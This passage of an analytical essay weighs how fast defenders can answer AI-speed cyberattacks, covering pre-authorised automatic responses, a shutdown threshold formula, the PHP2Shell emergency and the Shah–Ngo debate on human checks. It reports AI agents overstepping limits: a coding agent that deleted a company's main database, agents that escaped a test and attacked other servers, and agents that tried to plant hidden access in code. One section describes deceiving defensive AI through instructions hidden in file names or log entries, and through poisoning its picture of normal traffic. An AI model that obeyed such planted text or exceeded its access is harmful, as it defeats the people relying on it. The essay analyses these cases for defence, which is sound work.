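| France, 1940 | A central reserve, armies in Belgium, nearby factories | Largely | Armistice in six weeks |
| Soviet Union, 1941–45 | New divisions, factories in the east | Only in part | German defeat after nearly four years |
| Pacific, 1941–45 | Shipyards and factories in America | No | Japanese surrender after 44 months |
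| Slammer, 2003 | Restarts, patches, backups | It did not try | Near-total infection, then recovery |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | Control of addresses, clean-up tools | Only in part | Little damage, but millions of machines still infected |

France fits the condition less well than the table implies. Its government gave up while it still had a fleet and an empire, so an attacker may not need to take everything if the defender loses the will to continue. Conficker also fits poorly because neither side was consistently faster. The Soviet and Pacific wars support the condition best, because the attackers made enormous early gains and the richer side's reserves still arrived.

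This argument risks being circular, because anyone who knows that France fell can decide afterwards that its means of recovery must have been within reach. A fair test would list a defender's reserves and estimate both times before the outcome was known. Some officers made such estimates at the time. Yamamoto expected about a year of success at most and was roughly right, whereas Halder, though well informed, thought the Soviet reserves were nearly exhausted and was badly wrong.

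These cases are famous because the attackers were unusually fast, and many less dramatic wars might show no effect of tempo. The Gulf War of 1991, which Cavanaugh uses to argue that tactical speed did not bring strategic success, cannot test the fourth premise because the faster side was also far richer. Luft's article for The Strategy Bridge mentions two fast advances that failed: Germany's invasion of France in 1914, which depended on speed but was too inflexible, and General Douglas MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war. Both fit the condition because fresh troops arrived before the attacker could finish, but adding two more well-known examples does not make the sample representative.

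None of the attackers in these contests was an AI system. The armies grew tired and outran their supplies, the Slammer worm could not adapt, and the Conficker worm's author was probably one person or a small group. An AI attacker could combine some of Slammer's speed with the ability to adapt, and no earlier case shows how a contest with such an attacker would go.

Distance also protected the defenders in the wars that the faster side lost. German tanks needed months to approach Moscow, and Japan had no way to bomb Detroit. Networks offer no such protection unless somebody builds it in. At PocketOS, for example, the coding agent that deleted the company's main database could also reach the backups.

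## Deciding in advance so that machines can act at once

A pre-authorised action is a response that people approve in advance and a machine carries out when set conditions are met. With one in place, a committee does not have to meet during an attack. For example, it can agree months earlier that any computer that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute will lose its network connection. An automated service with limited powers can then enforce the rule at 3 a.m. without waking anyone.

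The main reply to the premise that committees cannot close the speed gap is that they can authorise a machine's actions in advance. The committee can then deliberate as slowly as ever before the attack, when a week's delay usually does little harm. This works only as far as the committee can foresee what an attacker will do, and only if it accepts that the machine will sometimes shut systems down for no good reason.

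### Speeding up the defender or slowing down the attacker

| Measure | Does it speed up the defender? | Does it slow down the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic isolation of machines | Yes, from hours to seconds | Only by making it start again elsewhere |
| Account lock-outs | Yes, if they cut off a stolen account | Yes, if they limit password guesses |
| Limits on data transfer | No | Yes |
| Human approval for risky steps | No | Yes |
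| Prepared alert levels | Yes | Only through the measures they switch on |
| Backups the attacker cannot reach | Only in recovering | No |

Automatic isolation removes the wait between alarm and action. At the Dutch institute, a rule that disconnected the helpdesk server as soon as the alarm sounded might have cut the attacker's time inside from 26 hours to about 20 minutes. This assumes that the alarm was clear enough to trigger the rule and that the attacker had no other way in.

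A limit on data transfer slows an attacker even if nobody has noticed the attack. If the company lets each account send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying ten terabytes through one account takes 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months, instead of about 22 hours. An attacker with 100 stolen accounts could still finish in about four days. The limit also needs exceptions, such as for the software that copies the company's databases every night, and a clever attacker will look for the accounts that have them.

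The delay from human approval hurts a committee in an emergency but helps it when an attacker's steps need approval. If three steps of a 40-minute attack need approval, and each approval takes two hours, the attack takes six hours and 40 minutes even if the attacker fools every approver. An approval rule stopped the agents in Unit 42's ransomware case from planting hidden access in the company's code.

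Alert levels are sets of measures agreed in advance. The lowest might put extra staff on call, the next might tighten transfer limits, and the highest might close all access from outside. In an emergency the committee only has to choose a level, which is much quicker than drafting and debating thirty separate orders. The committee can also let the engineer on duty raise the level one step without consulting it first.

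Backups limit the damage a fast attacker can do. Two common methods are to keep a copy on disks kept off the network and to use storage that blocks all deletions for thirty days, whoever requests them. *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026) reports an IBM executive's argument that faster attacks make recovery more urgent. Backups don't help with stolen data, though, because the owner cannot take it back.

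The defenders can choose all six measures because they own the network. Lohn's review of the arguments about attack and defence lists this control over the "digital terrain" among the defenders' advantages, along with their ability to make systems resilient. In his model of layered defence, removing intruders twice as fast helps exactly as much as doubling the time they need to get through each layer. A company that can't speed up its committee can therefore get the same benefit by slowing the attacker down.

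But Lohn also lists the need for reliability as one of the defenders' disadvantages. An attacker whose tool fails can try another, but a hospital harms its own patients if its security software wrongly disconnects the pharmacy.

### When to act without waiting

Suppose an alarm sounds, and the defenders must either shut a system down now or leave it running until the committee decides. Let C be the harm done by a wrongful shutdown. Let D be the damage that shutting down now prevents if the attack is real, minus the harm the shutdown itself does in that case.

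| | The attack is real | There is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down now | no avoidable loss | lose C |
| Wait for the committee | lose D | no loss |

If the probability of a real attack is p, shutting down has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and waiting has an expected cost of pD. Shutting down is better when pD > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + D) > C, so the defenders should act at once when

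p > C/(C + D).

Suppose a wrongful shutdown costs an online shop $20,000, while waiting ten hours for the committee during a real attack costs $180,000. Shutting down at once has the lower expected cost if the probability of a real attack is above 20,000/200,000, or 10%. If the attacker does damage ten times as fast, waiting costs $1.8 million and the threshold falls to about 1.1%. If instead the committee needs only two and a half hours, waiting costs $45,000 and the threshold rises to about 31%. So a faster attacker or a slower committee is a reason to act on weaker evidence. Good backups reduce the cost of waiting, so a company that has them can wait for stronger evidence.

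A slow committee lowers the threshold only if somebody else can undo a mistaken shutdown. Suppose the shop's $20,000 loss comes from losing $2,000 for each hour it stays closed, and only the committee can reopen it. A slower committee then raises C and D in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 10% however long the committee takes. If an engineer can check the alarm and reopen the shop within an hour, C falls to $2,000 and the threshold to about 1.1%, so it makes sense to start a shutdown on much weaker evidence. An automatic time limit on shutdowns has a similar effect, though an attacker who knows about the limit may wait for it to expire.

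White's different standards for an ambiguous crisis and an attack in progress follow the same logic. A mistaken military strike could start a war, so C is enormous. Once missiles are in the air, waiting is also very harmful.

### A hundred false alarms for each attack

Using the formula requires an estimate of p, and for most alarms p is tiny. Suppose that one alert in 100,000 comes from a real attack, and that the company's detector catches every real attack and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless alerts. Out of 100,000 alerts, it flags the real one and about 100 harmless ones (0.001 × 99,999). If every flag triggers a shutdown, there are about 100 wrongful shutdowns for each real attack. If the detector caught only half of the real attacks, there would be about 200 wrongful shutdowns for each attack it stopped.

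The probability that a flag from this detector signals a real attack is therefore 1/101, or just under 1%. Acting on a flag makes sense only if D is more than 100 times C. For the shop, D is nine times C, so a rule that closed the shop at every flag would cost about $2 million in wrongful shutdowns for each $180,000 it saved. Isolating a single machine might cost $200 each time, so a hundred mistakes would cost $20,000. A rule that isolated the machine at every flag would then be well worth having if doing so usually stopped the attack.

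The company could require a second check before closing the whole shop. If the second check wrongly confirms as attacks 1% of the harmless alerts that reach it, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, there will be about one wrongful shutdown for each real attack. In practice the two will share some mistakes, because an unusual but innocent event, such as a move to a new data centre, tends to trigger both.

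Alert levels help because they account for how common attacks currently are. If intruders have just hit three similar companies, perhaps one alert in 1,000 is real. The same detector then causes about one wrongful shutdown for each real attack, so the shop should close at once when the detector flags an attack, even though it should have stayed open on the same evidence a week earlier.

The formula becomes impractical when D is enormous. The escape of a hostile AI system might do so much damage that even a one-in-a-million suspicion would exceed the threshold, so defenders would have to shut down at nearly every alert. Nobody can estimate a probability of one in a million from an ambiguous log, and staff who lose their network every day will find a way to disable the rule. In such cases, it is probably better to make shutdowns less disruptive than to trigger them constantly.

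### The PHP emergency

After the reference numbers of two PHP flaws leaked on October 20, 2026, thousands of organisations had to choose between closing their websites and keeping them open for almost a day without a fix. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Researchers using AI models had helped to establish how dangerous they were, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026).

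Security agencies in Europe, Australia, Japan and Britain told PHP users to update immediately or go offline until they could, as The Straits Times reports in *Government websites go dark as vulnerabilities in programming language send shudder* (2026). Many went offline, including the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and took supporting services down until it could patch them safely (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the BBC and local authorities also rushed to protect their services, and that the BBC limited access to its sites.

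Waiting for the next morning's meeting would have been risky. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first apparent attempt to exploit the flaws on the security firm's decoy servers to 21:57 UTC on October 20. That was about seven hours after the leak and sixteen hours before the fix. Amazon found an attempt against its decoys from October 17, three days before the leak. It is unclear whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real server.

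The precaution caused disruption. *Na website-uitval wil 71 procent digitalisering afremmen* (2026) reports that 30% of the panel of the Dutch television programme Hart van Nederland said the outages had hindered them personally. Some sites stayed down for days. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre closed its own website just when people most wanted its advice, and had to direct them to pages on GitHub and LinkedIn.

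The large wave of attacks did not come. On the evening of October 21, the Dutch centre had seen no sign that anyone had abused the flaws, according to Nieuws.nl's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk* (2026). A day later it still had no confirmed abuse, but PowNed's *Geen 'actief misbruik' van PHP-lek volgens NCSC, diverse websites toch nog offline* (2026) mentions rising traffic that might have come from attackers looking for vulnerable sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported that the flaws had been exploited, but not in mass attacks. Six weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the emergency had been real or "mass hysteria".

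The quiet outcome does not show whether closing was a mistake, because the closures may have prevented some attacks. The decision should be judged by what the owners could reasonably believe on October 20. For a town council that would lose €10,000 by closing its site for a day and €500,000 from a break-in, the threshold is about 2%. The flaw let strangers run code and attempts were already under way, so the risk plausibly exceeded that. For a nursing home's medication system, C includes the risk of a patient getting the wrong drug, so the threshold could be far higher. Probably not every organisation that closed was right to do so.

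Some organisations found less disruptive precautions. DigiD closed its website for most of the day but kept running the login screen that other sites rely on. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, updated its firewall rules to block the attacks it saw, but warned customers that this was only a stopgap.

People made these decisions, and they made them unusually fast. The Dutch security expert Bert Hubert told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that officials began gathering information on the night of the leak. He attributed the speed to good links between security specialists, journalists and decision-makers, and said that policymakers take a warning seriously only when they see it in the news. An alert level agreed in advance would let them act without waiting for news coverage.

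PHP's own committee was the slowest to act. Signs of one flaw had appeared in 2024, but nobody had shown a practical attack, and the maintainers repeatedly failed to agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of the work, called the delay "a structural failure", and the project's security team is now moving to majority decisions. If the team had made that change two years earlier, it might have avoided the emergency.

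EenVandaag's *Lek in programmeertaal PHP* (2026) predicts that precautionary closures will become more common. Most websites can tolerate one day offline a year, but one day a month, or about 3% of the year, would give owners a strong reason to pay for ways to stay partly open.

### Rules that an attacker can learn

An attacker who knows a rule can trigger it on purpose. If a company with 1,000 employees locks any account for half an hour after five wrong passwords, an attacker can keep every employee out without breaking in, by making 5,000 wrong guesses every half hour, or fewer than three a second. The software locks the accounts immediately, while the people who could switch it off are still finding out why nobody can log in. Similarly, a rule that closed websites whenever a national agency issued a warning would let anyone who could forge a warning close them.

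Defenders can limit this kind of harm by capping what a rule may do without human approval. The software might lock at most 20 accounts an hour before asking a person, and never lock the emergency accounts that engineers use to repair it. But the cap also slows the response to a real attack. An attacker who has stolen 200 accounts would keep 180 of them for the first hour if no one approved more locks. The company has to decide whether it fears a mistaken shutdown of all its accounts more than an attack on them.

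An attacker can also learn a rule and stay within it, which defeats some rules much more than others. If a detector looks for a particular malicious program, an attacker who knows that can use a different one without slowing down. An attacker who knows about a rule against bursts of logins can avoid triggering it, but only by slowing down. If an account can send out only one gigabyte an hour, knowing the limit doesn't get the attacker past it. Defenders who expect an attacker to study them should therefore rely more on limits than on detection rules that work only while they are secret.

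### Deceiving the defenders' AI

AI services that sort alarms or choose responses are also vulnerable because they read material that the attacker may have created. Language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction, so an intruder might use a file name or log entry to tell the model to treat the activity as a routine test. An attacker might instead generate odd but harmless traffic for weeks, until the service learns to classify it as normal. The attacker might also fake an attack on the backup machines, hoping that the service will disconnect them before the real attack starts.

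The usual defence against deception is to give each service little authority. If a service can only isolate one machine for an hour, deceiving it once deprives the company of one machine for an hour. A single guardian agent of the kind Leventov wants would respond to a wider range of attacks, but an attacker who deceived it could turn all of its powers against the people it protects. This is a good argument for limiting each service's authority, but it barely addresses the opposite failure, in which the deceived service does nothing. Simple rules help prevent that failure. A cap on data transfer, for example, works without interpreting the attacker's messages, so those messages can't deceive it.

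Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* suggests why narrow authority may not be enough. He sums up his objection to Drexler as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In a defence, weak services may miss an attack that can be detected only by examining all the alarms together, and a service that receives all the alarms is a more valuable target for deception.

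### Situations no rule foresaw

No committee will foresee everything. Before July 2026, few companies would have written a rule for an attack by hundreds of agents that had got out of another company's test. But Hugging Face did not need to know whose agents they were to disconnect a server. Containment rules can often work without an explanation of the attack, which gives the committee time to find one. For unfamiliar events, a sensible default is to take the least disruptive reversible step and alert a person.

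That default is much harder to apply to other people's machines. A cloud company could put the conditions for an emergency suspension into its contracts now, so that cutting off a paying customer wouldn't have to wait for its lawyers' approval. But the company and its customer would bear the losses from a wrongful suspension, while most of the benefit of a justified one would go to strangers. A company that counts only its own losses will use too small a D and wait too long, unless a law or an insurance fund spreads the losses from wrongful suspensions more widely.

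Some decisions will always need fresh judgement, such as when to reconnect a hospital or whether to accuse a foreign state. People would probably make them with an AI adviser, and it matters how much time the human check would add.

### A check or a stop button

Ngo predicted that the pursuit of efficiency would push people out of decisions made by AI services. In a 2019 discussion with him about Drexler's report, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed about tactical decisions that need a quick response, as in combat or surgery. But he expected people to stay involved in strategic decisions for a long time, because they are risk-averse. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, nearly always following its directions after checking that they don't lead onto a closed road.

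Shah then considered the objection that companies run by AI would outcompete the rest. He thought a human check would not have to slow a company much, because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the person would only have to confirm that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

Ngo replied that this kind of human involvement was irrelevant, since the AI would be doing as it liked while a person held a finger over the stop button. Ngo compared the AI to a chief executive and the people to its board of directors. Shah answered that people have considerable control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal.

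Shah and Ngo were partly talking about different things, Shah about time and Ngo about control. Both can be right, since a check that takes almost no time may also catch almost nothing. Suppose an adviser drafts a plan in one minute and a manager reads the summary and approves it in four. The cycle takes five minutes, which is fast enough against an attacker that moves every ten. If the manager checks the summary against the logs, she may need two hours, during which the attacker makes twelve moves.

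Shah's comparison with Google Maps works because a driver can see a closed road through the windscreen, which is a quick check that doesn't depend on the map. A manager who must approve cutting off a network often has only the adviser's own report to go on. A simple, separate source of evidence, such as a phone call to an engineer who can see the server, would give her more control than another hour with the report.

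A stop button also differs from an approval in what happens when nobody responds. If the manager is asleep, a plan that needs her approval waits until morning, while a plan she can only stop goes ahead. A stop button is enough for isolating a laptop, because she can reconnect it when she wakes up. But it is nearly useless if the plan is to delete a database, because the data may be gone before she reaches the button. Defenders can therefore let machines take reversible steps at once and require approval for the others. However, an attacker that needs only one irreversible success will aim for cases where the defenders' response is also irreversible and so must wait for approval.

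Shah also thought that if powerful unified agents took long enough to arrive, people could first use AI services to set up global systems able to control them, much as governments now control most people. Ngo answered that this would require very powerful services and very good global coordination, both of which he considered unlikely. Shah guessed the chance was about 5%, a number he said he had completely made up. That guess was for a worldwide system, whereas a company can set its own servers to disconnect automatically without any other country's consent.
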